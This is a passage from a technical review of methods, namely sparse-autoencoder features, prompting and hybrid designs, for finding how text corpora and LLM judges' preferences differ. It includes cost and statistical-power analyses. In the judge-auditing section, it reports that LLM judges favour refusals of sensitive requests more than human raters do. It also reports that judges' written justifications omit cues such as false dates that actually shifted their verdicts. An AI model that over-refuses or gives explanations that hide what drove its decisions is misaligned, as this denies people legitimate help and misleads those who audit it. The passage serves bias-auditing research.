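The same calculation gives about 113% for Claude and 100% for Gemini, so the headline figure is the largest of the three.

The plain SAE achieved 35% of the supervised methods' improvement in AUC over guessing for GPT-5.1, 44% for Claude and 47% for Gemini. The 18 features with reliable descriptions would probably achieve less on their own, because these figures also include the 14 features without one. An auditor who read the 18 descriptions would know some of a judge's tendencies but could not confidently predict most of its verdicts.

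Selecting from a dictionary four times as large raised the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02, so a larger dictionary of the same kind seems unlikely to close the gap. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap to nonlinearity, meaning that a judge's choices depend on combinations of properties that a weighted sum can't capture. They may be right, but the gap could also arise because the supervised network had the prompt and the SAE did not. Training the network without the prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

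Part of the gap could also come from how the data was split. The researchers split it into training and test sets once for the network and again for the regression that produced the AUCs, but they don't state whether the two splits matched. If the splits differed, the network had already trained on many of the regression's test pairs, which would inflate the supervised results.

Some verdicts depend on the order of the answers rather than their content. Claude chose the second answer in 61.2% of pairs, although the order was random, so the order must have decided at least 22% of its verdicts (61.2% minus 38.8%). The corresponding minimums are about 6% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini. A dictionary of differences between texts doesn't include this bias, but an auditor can measure it by swapping the answers.

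### Where the judges differ from people

To compare judges with people, Wedgwood and colleagues calculated how much each feature changed an answer's win rate, controlling for length. They didn't control for the other features, so the same preference can count toward two overlapping features.

The results confirmed earlier findings that LLM judges favour refusals more than people do. Fulfilling a potentially sensitive request helped an answer about four points less with Claude than with human raters. For clearly inappropriate or harmful requests, the gap was about six points for both Claude and GPT-5.1. Claude was the only judge to penalise answers that expressed a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI.

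One of the less expected differences was that all three judges favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people had the opposite preference.

 

Framing a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience, rather than emotions and empathy, lowered an answer's win rate with both people and language-model judges, but by at least seven percentage points more with the judges.

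GPT-5.1 also preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. The feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the pairs where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that a preference for refusals explains some of the apparent favouritism. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because an average feature in this SAE is active in about one pair in eight anyway.

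### Less agreement than guessing

The researchers also analysed 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving legal or academic advice, with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. They report that Reddit users liked bot comments pointing to external resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disliked these comments. GPT-5.1 was also more favourable, by about 16 points, to comments that clarified facts or formal processes instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology. On academic questions, it preferred long, formal comments, while Reddit users apparently preferred short, informal ones.

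However, GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit labels only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With this many pairs, neither chance nor noisy votes can explain the result. Stanford, which published the original version of the dataset, warns that visible scores influence later voters, but such noise would normally pull agreement towards 50%, not below it.

One possible explanation is that the study reversed the labels. In Stanford's data, a label of 1 means that users preferred the first comment, but in Wedgwood and colleagues' regression it means that the rater preferred the second answer. GPT-5.1 agreed with people 70% of the time on the other datasets. If the study copied Stanford's labels without converting them, the same rate of agreement would appear as 30%.

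*Dataset Featurization* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. In its regression on Stanford's Reddit data, users favoured longer, more detailed comments. The regression wasn't specific to legal and academic advice, so users of those two forums could still have unusual tastes. Nobody has confirmed a reversal, but comparing a few labels with the vote counts in the dataset would settle the question.

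If the labels are reversed, the reported preferences of Reddit users are reversed too, and many of the disagreements with GPT-5.1 would shrink or disappear. The findings about GPT-5.1's preferences and the results on the other three datasets would not change.

### Asking a language model what a judge favours

Wedgwood and colleagues didn't show a language model the judges' choices and ask what explained them, so we can't tell from their results whether features reveal more than prompting would.

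Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tried prompting on a similar problem in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. A language model read several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposed properties that might explain the scores. They didn't mention reward models in its instructions, because the language model might then have listed known biases. They also reversed the scores, so that it would look for faults in the answers that the reward model had scored highest.

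To test each proposal, another model added the property to an answer while changing as little else as possible. A property counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for the answer. A language model then wrote variations on the most promising candidates, and the process repeated. This produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics. Ten of them had significant effects on both the reward and Claude's preference on new prompts.

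The strangest bias was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to political questions. The proposer had noticed a typo in one answer. Typos lowered the reward, but a later variation with extra spacing raised it. Finding this bias required a search that created new answers. None of the original answers had triple spaces, so neither features nor prompting could have found it by comparing those answers alone.

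Wang and colleagues also planted biases to test whether the proposer would suggest them. The proposer did best when a property appeared in some sampled answers but not others. But it often suggested affirmative openings such as "Sure" even when their effect on the reward was small relative to noise, so it relied partly on something other than the scores. The researchers describe their initial attempts with SAE features as "not as fruitful" but give no numbers, so this is weak evidence against features.

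*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used prompting to find biases in seven small LLM judges. A "teacher" model read the judges' mistakes and their explanations, then proposed biases. To test each proposal, the teacher rewrote wrong answers to appeal to the supposed bias. The method accepted between 14 and 48 biases per judge, which raised error rates by 6.9 points on average.

These counts are probably too high. Any increase in errors was enough for acceptance, so a rewrite that only added noise could pass about half the time. Length also affects the error rate. On another benchmark, rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length. Cutting may have removed some of the biased content too, so the true effect could lie in between.

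*RewardExplainer* (2026) used a model trained to explain a reward model's choices. The trained model identified six possible biases from 50 answer pairs, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. None of these studies ran an SAE method on the same judge for a full comparison.

### When a judge labels its own features

In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 was one of the judges and also wrote the feature labels. GPT-5-mini, a model from the same family, checked the labels. If GPT-5.1 misclassifies overconfident answers as clear, it might label a feature for overconfident answers "gives a clear, direct answer", and GPT-5-mini might match that label to the same answers. The label would then pass the check, and GPT-5.1's bias toward overconfident answers would look like a preference for clarity.

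The damage would be limited to the label, because GPT-5.1 plays no part in training the SAE and the regression measures its actual choices, however it labels the feature. A feature that GPT-5.1 can't describe stays in the results, so an auditor can still see that it predicts verdicts and show the relevant pairs to a person or to another company's model. Repeating the whole labelling step would take only 32 descriptions and 3,200 checks.

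With direct prompting, a blind spot shared by the proposer and the judge can cause problems earlier, when hypotheses are proposed. If the proposer misses a difference, it produces no hypothesis about it, and the auditor has no sign that one is missing. A proposer that has the same biases as the judge may also attribute a choice to the chosen answer's helpfulness when the judge was responding to its length.

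*BiasScope* provides a rough check on this risk. With Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, the method accepted 27 biases for a smaller Qwen judge and 29 for a Llama judge. With GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, it accepted 19 for each. The Qwen teacher found about as many biases in the Qwen judge as in the Llama judge, but the counts don't reveal whether it missed particular ones.

Asking a judge to explain its own verdicts is riskier than auditing it with embedding features. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers added false dates and sources to answers. Labelling an answer as new instead of old shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points on a creative writing dataset, yet the judges' justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that judges rarely acknowledged such cues, and that closed models acknowledged them less than open-weight models did.

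Auditors can avoid relying on those justifications by using a separate model. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to explain another's decisions about harmful content, then merged the explanations into general rules. For one judge, the rules reproduced 71% to 98% of its decisions, depending on the dataset. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested proposed biases on models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Some factors, such as Spanish fluency, affected the decisions even though the models didn't cite them in their reasoning.

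Testing a judge on edited answers is less exposed to a shared blind spot, because the test measures the judge's own verdict. The model that edits the answers can still introduce other changes, which is why Wang and colleagues used editing models from three companies. They also relied on Claude to decide what was undesirable, and that problem is harder to fix. If Claude and the reward model share a bad preference, the method can't count it as a bias. The method can also count a reasonable preference as a bias. For example, one of the ten significant biases was a preference for suggesting professional support if a conspiracy theory was causing the user distress.

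Using another company's model reduces the problem but may not remove it. Wedgwood and colleagues' three judges came from different companies, yet they agreed with one another more often than with people. That difference may partly reflect inconsistent human ratings, but it may also reflect preferences the judges share, which only a check by people could reveal.

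## How cost and coverage change with the size of the corpus

An LLM judge can produce verdicts on millions of answers, and most analysts would not pay for a language model to read that much text repeatedly. On corpora of this size, learned features are much cheaper than prompting methods that check every hypothesis on every text, but most of the saving disappears if the prompting method checks its hypotheses on a sample. The features' advantage in coverage is more lasting, because an analyst can count them in every text, which can reveal differences too rare for a proposer to notice.

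### What each route costs

Checking C candidate hypotheses against every text in a corpus of N texts takes C × N annotations. Checking 20 hypotheses against the 114,000 speech excerpts that Movva and colleagues used would take 2.28 million. Their reported costs imply that one annotation by GPT-4o-mini used about 600 tokens and cost about a hundredth of a cent in January 2025, so the full check would have cost roughly $220.

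HypotheSAEs needs annotations only to choose between candidate labels:

20 features × 3 labels × 200 texts = 12,000 annotations

This number does not depend on the size of the corpus. It is also enough to get most of the available quality. Choosing from three labels instead of using a single one raised average F1 by 0.04, while choosing from five would add only another 0.01 and require 8,000 more annotations.

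HypoGeniC and NLParam have no such limit. They cost $11 and $70 on 20,000 excerpts, so if cost grows in proportion to the number of texts, they would cost about $63 and $400 on all 114,000.

But this gap comes from how the methods allocate their annotations, and a prompting method can allocate them differently. Checking C candidates on a fixed sample of n texts takes C × n annotations, which doesn't depend on N either. For example, checking 60 candidates on 200 texts each also takes 12,000 annotations. Zhong and colleagues already worked this way in 2022.

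The features route also uses more tokens as N grows, because a model has to process every text once. If Jiang and colleagues had compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna on 100 times as many answers, their reader model would have processed 34 million tokens instead of 0.34 million, while labelling would still have taken 0.36 million. Their prompting baselines would have needed 130 to 170 million. The features route would therefore have gone from using about half as many tokens as the baselines to using a quarter or a fifth as many. However, a proposer that read only a sample would need no more tokens than it did for the small corpus.

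### How many texts it takes to confirm a difference

A sample is only useful if it is large enough to confirm the difference. If a property occurs in a share p₁ of one set and p₂ of the other, the number of texts needed from each set is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real difference. For a threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detection, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.8. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 hypotheses, it is about 14.9.

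| Share of texts with the property | Texts per set, one hypothesis | Texts per set, 20 hypotheses | Annotations for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% against 3% | 750 | 1,420 | 57,000 |
| 2% against 1% | 2,300 | 4,400 | 176,000 |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 9,400 | 17,900 | 714,000 |

The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, so confirming a difference in ten million texts takes no more annotations than confirming it in 100,000. The required sample grows with rarity, roughly doubling each time both shares halve. A corpus of 10,000 texts is too small to confirm the difference in the last row.

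These figures assume that the annotator makes no mistakes. If it wrongly marked 2% of the texts that lack the property, most of the marked texts in the last row would be errors, and the sample needed for 20 hypotheses would rise from 17,900 to about 115,000 per set. For rare properties, a more accurate annotator can therefore be a better choice than a cheaper one.

### What a proposer can see

A hypothesis must be proposed before it can be confirmed on a sample, and a small sample may not contain the property that would suggest it. A property that occurs in 6% of texts is absent from a random sample of 20 with probability 0.94²⁰, or about 29%. One that occurs in 0.5% of texts is absent about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing the property at least once, the sample needs about 3/p texts, where p is the share of texts that have it. That is about 50 texts at 6% and 600 at 0.5%.

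A property that appears in a text may go unnoticed, because a single answer has hundreds of properties and nothing marks one of them as more common in its set. In samples of 600 texts from each set, a property that occurs in 0.5% of the first set and 0.25% of the second would appear, on average, three times in the first sample and once or twice in the second. The first sample would contain more cases about two times in three, but about one time in six the second would contain more, wrongly suggesting that the property is more common in the second set.

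Repeated sampling helps a lot with moderately rare properties, but much less with very rare ones. Suppose that a proposer detects a property if at least two of 20 texts from one set have it and none of 20 from the other do. If the property occurs in 6% of the first set and 3% of the second, this happens in 18% of prompts, so it is almost certain to happen at least once in thirty. If the rates are 0.5% and 0.25%, it happens in only 0.4% of prompts, and the chance over thirty prompts is 12%. Running more prompts samples more texts with the property, but they are spread across prompts, so no single prompt contains them all.

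Repetition also produces more false leads, each of which uses up annotations. In about one prompt in five, a property that occurs in 6% of the texts in both sets will look like a clean difference in one direction or the other.

The alternative is to show the proposer more texts at once. Several current models can process about a million tokens at a time (their context window), which is enough for roughly 1,650 answers of 300 tokens from each set. The property in the last example would then occur about eight times in one set and four in the other, and a property found in 6% of one set and 3% of the other would occur about 100 and 50 times. The model would still have to add up these occurrences across the prompt.

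### How well models count over long inputs

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of counting. It filled long prompts with short texts, such as reviews and questions, whose categories were unstated but easy to judge. Models had to answer questions about the whole collection, such as which category was most common. Some questions were about how the mix of categories differed before and after a certain date, which amounts to comparing two sets of texts.

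Most models scored below 50% with 128,000 tokens of input, mainly because they were bad at combining many easy judgements into a total. Misjudging individual texts mattered less, since adding the correct category next to every text raised the scores of four models by only 1 to 11 points. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit on reasoning in 45% of cases and returned no answer. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer at that length, attempting only 32% of the questions and getting about half of those right.

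Later models have not solved the problem. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that several did well on the easier tasks but all did much worse as the tasks became harder. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still described the synthetic half of OOLONG as unsaturated by frontier models. The newest models may count better, but an analyst shouldn't assume that a proposer's answer reflects all 3,300 texts in its prompt.

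OOLONG is easier than finding differences because it gives the model the categories, whereas a proposer has to think of a property before it can count anything. But OOLONG also requires exact counts, which a proposer doesn't need because the validator counts afterwards. A model that scores 50% on OOLONG could still be good at proposing common differences. Rare differences are harder to find, as when a language model kept missing the planted correlations among 1,000 texts.

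Systems that divide the work do much better. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a model given the whole document scored 59% on a sample of OOLONG questions with inputs of up to four million tokens. An agent that could write code and pass parts of the work to copies of itself scored 81% with GPT-5 and 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026), having a model extract each relevant record while a separate program kept the tally was 56 to 63 points more accurate than having the model read everything and answer directly.

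However, such systems bring back a cost for every text. *LCM* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 can send each item to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify. Each classification is the same operation as an annotation, so classifying all N texts for C properties again takes C × N annotations.

Long prompts also cost more to answer. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured three open-weight models on rented chips and found that generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token context window as with a 16,000-token one. The extra cost matters little for a proposer that writes ten short hypotheses, but more for one that reasons about every text. They also found that frontier models lost little or no accuracy on a range of long tasks when the models worked in short contexts and regularly condensed their notes. But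 many of those tasks require finding particular facts, and notes that keep a few facts may not preserve a small difference in frequency between the two sets.

### What features can and cannot see

An analyst who has features can count them over the whole corpus at almost no extra cost. Detecting a feature that is active on 0.5% of one side's excerpts and 0.25% of the other's would require about 32,500 excerpts a side, after a Bonferroni correction for all 4,096 features. The corpus of speeches is large enough, with about 57,000 excerpts from each party. A proposer that reads a few thousand texts could not detect such a small difference as reliably, and the advantage of counting features grows with the corpus.

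The calculation assumes that the dictionary has a feature for the property, which becomes less likely as the property gets rarer. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole corpus, and a property found in one text in 270 contributes little to the total error. The SAE may represent those texts with broader features instead. In the dictionary for speeches, the average feature was active on at most 0.8% of excerpts, so a feature for such a property is possible. WIMHF's dictionary of 32 features is much too coarse. On headlines, Movva and colleagues combined a dictionary of 256 features with one of 32, so that both narrow and broad features were available to the regression.

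The selection step can also discard rare features, because the lasso favours features that improve predictions over the whole corpus, and a rare feature improves few of them. Jiang and colleagues kept only features whose frequencies differed by more than three percentage points, which would exclude a property found in 2.5% of one chatbot's answers and none of another's. Analysts can change these settings, but a lower cut-off leaves more features to label and test.

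A corpus can also be too small to train a good dictionary, as the headlines may have been. An analyst with a few hundred survey answers can use a ready-made dictionary instead, as Carlson (2025) does in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. Carlson runs the answers through a language model with a ready-made SAE, which takes about an hour on one rented chip, and then tests every feature for a difference between the groups.

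A borrowed dictionary solves the training problem, but testing thousands of features still produces many false positives. In Carlson's example, 100 of 10,000 features really differ. Even if testing each at the 0.05 threshold found all 100, it would also flag about 495 that differ by chance, so 83% of the findings would be false. A Bonferroni correction would prevent this, but with 300 texts in each group it would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in how often a common property appears. Carlson uses a less strict method that limits the chance of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries. Prompting is at less of a disadvantage with so few texts, since all 600 fit into one prompt.

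More text does not help if the embeddings don't capture the property, and they largely don't capture correctness. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings also tend to represent what a text is about rather than how it behaves. When they searched for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, embeddings returned a text that discussed such loops, while their token-level features returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. Embeddings also grouped solutions to maths problems by subject, such as money or travel, while features chosen for reasoning style separated solutions that set out steps from those that explained their logic.

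### Falling prices

The prices behind most published comparisons are nearly two years old. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 2.28 million annotations that would have cost $220 in January 2025 would now cost little more than a dollar.

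That is probably too optimistic for annotation. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. GPT-4o-mini's level was no longer new in January 2025, so the slower rate is a better guide, and it gives a cost of about $10. Their benchmarks also cover maths, science and games of skill rather than judging texts. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more, from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

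Analysts may not see these savings if they keep switching to better models. Movva gives a cost of $3.50 for testing hypotheses on Yelp reviews with newer models, which is just under a hundredth of a cent per annotation, about the same as in January 2025. The comparison is rough because the texts are different, but it suggests that newer models improved accuracy instead of lowering the cost.

### One comparison and fifty

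Features still save money in the following example. A company has 100,000 chatbot answers and wants 20 hypotheses, each tested on 1,420 answers from each set. If embedding an answer costs a tenth as much as an annotation, embedding all 100,000 costs as much as 10,000 annotations.

For one comparison, the features method uses those 10,000 annotations, plus 12,000 to choose labels and 57,000 for testing. A prompting method could also use 12,000 annotations to check 60 candidates on 200 answers each, and then 57,000 to test the best 20. The stronger model processes about the same amount of text in both methods, since writing 60 labels from 20 texts each and running 30 prompts with 40 texts each both involve 1,200 texts. Prompting therefore needs slightly fewer annotations overall, 69,000 compared with 79,000.

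Suppose the company wants to compare the same answers grouped in fifty different ways, for instance by the rater's country, age group or profession. The prompting method has to start again for each comparison. With a dictionary of 256 features, the company can reuse the embeddings, the feature labels and the annotations of the test answers, provided that each grouping splits those answers fairly evenly.

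| Method | Annotations, one comparison | Annotations, fifty comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 79,000 | at most 890,000 |
| Prompting, candidates checked on samples | 69,000 | 3.45 million |
| Prompting, candidates checked on every text | 6 million | 300 million |

Reusing a label saves 3,440 annotations, 600 for choosing it and 2,840 for testing it. Reusing three labels saves enough to cover the cost of the embeddings, so the features method could break even on the second comparison. Over fifty comparisons, at a hundredth of a cent per annotation, it costs $89, about a quarter of the $345 for prompting with samples.

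The company could also store the annotations for prompted hypotheses and reuse them when a later comparison produced the same hypothesis. This would narrow the gap, but the proposer would still have to read new samples for each comparison. Using features saves work but limits all fifty comparisons to the same 256 features, while a proposer can suggest hypotheses specific to each one.

For short texts, a difference of a few hundred dollars will rarely decide which method to use. The difference becomes serious when the texts are long or only an expensive model can judge them. If each text were 100 times as long, as the records of AI agents can be, one comparison would cost about $700 with either method, and fifty would cost about $34,500 with prompting. Features would save the most money in such cases, if they work on texts of that length.

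## Designs that combine features and prompting

Several designs try to combine the full counts that learned features allow with a language model's freedom to propose almost any property, though they divide the work differently. Researchers have compared two of them, NLParam and conditional hypothesis generation, with both features alone and prompting alone on texts, but each comparison used a weak prompting method.

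| Design | What the features or embeddings do | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Guided proposing | Determine which texts the proposer reads | Proposes hypotheses and checks them on every text |
| Selection within subgroups | Supply candidates for a regression that controls for known facts | Labels the selected features |
| Large-scale testing | Supply thousands of candidates for one statistical test | Labels the features that pass |
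| Pooling | Produce one list of hypotheses | Produces a second list and checks both |
| Agentic search | Act as tools for searching and counting | Decides what to examine next |

### Learned signals that guide the proposer

A model that proposes differences after reading random texts may miss the informative ones. The 2022 GPT-3 system used a classifier to choose the texts, and Pope and colleagues clustered the prompts first. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further with NLParam, which learns a separate signal for each hypothesis.

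NLParam produces a logistic regression in which each predictor is a property described in words, equal to 1 if a text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The hard part is finding the K properties that minimise the loss, which measures how badly the regression predicts the label. Gradient descent can't search through phrases because it needs quantities it can change by tiny amounts, so NLParam starts with numerical stand-ins for the properties.

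1. Give each property a direction v in embedding space, and score each text by the dot product v · e, where e is the text's embedding. Adjust the directions and the regression weights in turn until the scores predict the label well. This amounts to training a small network with K units.
2. For each direction, show a language model some texts sorted by score and ask what the high-scoring ones have in common. Annotate the texts for each suggested name, and keep the five names whose annotations correlate best with the scores.
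3. Find the property that the regression would miss least. Learn a new direction to replace it while the other properties stay fixed, and name that direction in the same way. Keep whichever of the old name and the five new ones gives the lowest loss.
4. Repeat step 3, ten times in the main experiments.

Because the other properties stay in the regression, each new direction has to explain something they don't.

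Zhong and colleagues tested this on 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. They also ran five clustering tasks without labels, in which the properties had to describe natural groups. The table shows how well the properties matched the true ones, measured by F1.

| Version | News classes | Clustering, average |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with no testing | 0.51 | 0.27 |
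| Learned directions, named once | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Repeated testing of names, without learned directions | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Full NLParam | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The third row is the most informative because its method is close to prompting with a validator. That method achieves most of the improvement over plain prompting. The learned directions add only 0.05 and 0.08, so comparing only the first and last rows would overestimate their value.

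NLParam can also use the analyst's goal. Given one sentence asking for the type of skill required, it recovered all five subject areas in a set of maths problems. But the goal affects only the names, because it is given to the language model and isn't used in gradient descent.

The main drawback is the number of annotations required. A model must annotate every text for a name before NLParam can calculate that name's loss. One run on 1,024 chatbot conversations tried about 100 names, which took about 100,000 annotations. At that rate, a corpus of 100,000 texts would need ten million annotations, whereas HypotheSAEs would still need 12,000 to choose its labels. Zhong and colleagues suggest training a small, cheap model to do the annotation. They also acknowledge that many of the names overlap.

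In their later comparison, Movva and colleagues found that NLParam produced about half as many significant hypotheses as HypotheSAEs and slightly more than HypoGeniC. One likely reason for the gap with HypotheSAEs is that a direction trained only to predict the label may not match any concept a person would recognise.

### Differences within subgroups

A property can predict the label for reasons that don't interest the analyst, or it can matter a lot in one part of the corpus but show no effect across the whole. Xu and colleagues address both problems by letting researchers specify covariates, known facts about each text such as its subject or date. Their method, conditional hypothesis generation, keeps the SAE from HypotheSAEs and changes only the regression that selects features.

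Suppose that raters like lists in answers to technical questions and dislike them in answers to personal ones.

| Questions | Preferred answers with a list | Dispreferred answers with a list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | +20 points |
| Personal | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | −20 points |
| All | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0 |

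The ordinary lasso would ignore lists, because they don't predict preference overall. The first of the two new methods, interaction-lasso, adds more columns to the regression. With a single covariate, it predicts the label from

Zβ + Cδ + (Z × C)γ

where Z is the table of features, C is 1 for technical questions and 0 for personal ones, and Z × C contains each feature multiplied by C. A feature's coefficient is therefore β for personal questions and β + γ for technical ones. In the example, β is about −1 and γ about +2, before the penalty shrinks them. The method ranks each feature by the larger of |β| and |γ|, so lists would now rank high.

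The extra columns are a drawback. Combining 4,096 features with three covariates produces 12,288 of them, and most are nearly all zeros because a product is nonzero only where the feature is active and the text belongs to the subgroup.

The second method, demeaned-reweighted-lasso, deals with confounders and small subgroups. Suppose 600 of 1,000 Republican speeches are procedural, compared with 300 of 1,000 Democratic ones. Half of each party's procedural speeches contain a phrase, and no other speeches do. The phrase appears in 300 Republican speeches and 150 Democratic ones, so the ordinary lasso would probably select it, even though the parties use it equally often in procedural speeches.

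For each text, the method subtracts the subgroup's average from every feature and from the label. In this example, both parties' procedural speeches match the subgroup's average for the phrase, so the phrase no longer predicts party. The method also gives more weight to texts in small subgroups, so a subgroup of 100 texts counts as much as one of 900. It assumes that a difference has the same direction in every subgroup, so the +20 and −20 in the example with lists would still cancel out.

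#### Planted differences

Xu and colleagues planted differences in summaries of bills from the US Congress. For example, among health bills, one set might have bills about mental health and the other bills about the drug industry. The covariates gave the topic but not the subtopic. In a harder version, the target topics made up 20% of one set and 80% of the other. In a third version, the two sets swapped subtopics in 2011, and the covariate was the period. The scores are F1.

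| Method | Balanced | Target topics rare in one set | Reversed in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Prompting with covariates shown | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| SAE with ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| SAE with demeaned-reweighted-lasso | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| SAE with interaction-lasso | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hypotheses from random texts | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Hypotheses from texts chosen using the answer | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

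Each new method did well on the problem it was designed for and poorly on the other, so an analyst has to know which problem they have. The ordinary lasso did no better than random texts in the last two columns.

Prompting did worse than random texts when the target topics were rare, but its hypotheses may still have been true. The most obvious difference between the two sets was their overall mix of topics, and a method that reported it would be correct but get little credit. Each method could also give only three hypotheses.

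The prompting baseline was also basic. GPT-4.1 read 100 texts from each set and listed hypotheses, which no validator filtered. Using GPT-5.4 or a different number of texts did not consistently improve the results. The simplest way to make prompting conditional is to run the proposer separately on each subgroup, much as Pope and colleagues did with their clusters. Xu and colleagues instead attached covariate labels to a mixed sample. An analyst using prompting can also check every hypothesis within each subgroup during validation.

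#### Real lessons and speeches

The evidence from real data is more limited. Xu and colleagues compared ten hypotheses from demeaned-reweighted-lasso with ten from the ordinary lasso on each of two datasets. One dataset was the congressional speeches, and the other was transcripts of maths lessons that experts had rated for how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. Most of the hypotheses appeared on both lists. Two specialists per dataset rated the rest for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.10 for the new method and 2.50 for the ordinary lasso.

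That average covers only five hypotheses from each method. Some of the new ones were clearly better suited to the question. For example, the new method found that better-rated teachers had students explain concepts to one another, while the ordinary lasso found that these teachers spent less time on tasks such as handing out papers. But for three of the five new hypotheses, the share of matching texts differed by less than two percentage points between the full text sets.

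Requests for unanimous consent, which mark the majority party, stayed on the list even though the covariate separated procedural speeches from policy speeches. All the speeches come from the 109th Congress, when Republicans controlled both chambers, so no covariate can separate party from majority status. The method can correct only for confounders that the researcher thinks of and that vary within the corpus.

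### Thousands of features in one test

HypotheSAEs and conditional hypothesis generation both use the label to choose a few features. Carlson's framework tests every feature in a ready-made dictionary and then has a language model describe only those that pass. Because the dictionary existed before the data, the analyst can use the same texts to search and to test.

The Bonferroni correction can be stricter than necessary because it allows for the worst possible correlation between features. Carlson instead limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 5 and a limit of 5%, the procedure works as follows.

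1. Calculate a test statistic for each feature, such as the difference between the two sets divided by its standard error.
2. Simulate the statistics that would arise if no feature differed. To do this, multiply each text's deviations from the averages by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, then add them up. All of a text's features share the same random number, so features that occur together in the data also rise and fall together in the simulation.
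3. Record the fifth-largest statistic in each of many simulations. The threshold is the value that this statistic exceeds in only 5% of them.
4. Accept the features above the threshold. If there are at least five, recalculate the threshold for the remaining features, which may allow more to pass.

Five false discoveries can occur only if at least five features with no real difference exceed the threshold, and the chance of that in the simulation is 5% or less. Carlson proves that the method still works in large samples when features far outnumber texts, if k is small.

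An analyst can also limit the share of false discoveries. Suppose the procedure accepts 162 features, of which at most four are likely to be false. The analyst can add the 13 features with the next-largest statistics. Even if all 13 are false, at most 17 of the 175 features are likely to be false, just under 10%. If the procedure accepts only 17 features, four false ones would be 24%, so it can't guarantee a 10% limit.

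#### Inflation stories and office emails

Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which some participants read an expert's account of how pent-up demand after the pandemic had caused inflation. The next day, participants explained inflation in their own words. The original researchers had coded the answers by hand for 16 explanations. Using 758 answers, the new procedure accepted 162 of 5,420 features, compared with 97 under a Bonferroni correction. In a related experiment with 673 answers, it accepted 17 features, compared with three under Bonferroni.

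The features confirmed the main result that participants who had read the account mentioned demand more often. The original researchers had also found fewer mentions of an energy crisis, but no feature about energy became significantly rarer. Features about the war in Ukraine and about other countries did, which suggests a shift away from international causes in general rather than from energy in particular. Features for greed and for President Biden taking office became more common, which the hand coding had missed.

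Another reanalysis compared emails by professionals who did or didn't have access to ChatGPT. The procedure accepted 128 features from just 138 emails. Access to ChatGPT led to more reassuring language, fewer exclamation marks and more use of "I hope this email finds you well". Three features responded to that phrase, so the number of distinct differences is smaller than 128. In Carlson's simulations, the limit on false discoveries held in all but the smallest samples, so a result from so few emails needs some caution.

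The limit also applies to features, not to their labels. Carlson checks each label by having a language model use it to predict which held-out texts activate the feature, and counts accuracy above 75% as good. This is too lenient for rare features. If a feature is active on 5% of texts, a label that fits no texts at all is still 95% accurate. Precision and recall, which the framework also allows, would expose such a label. It would be better still to check whether the labelled property itself differs between the sets, but the email study held out only about 35 texts, far too few to confirm most differences.

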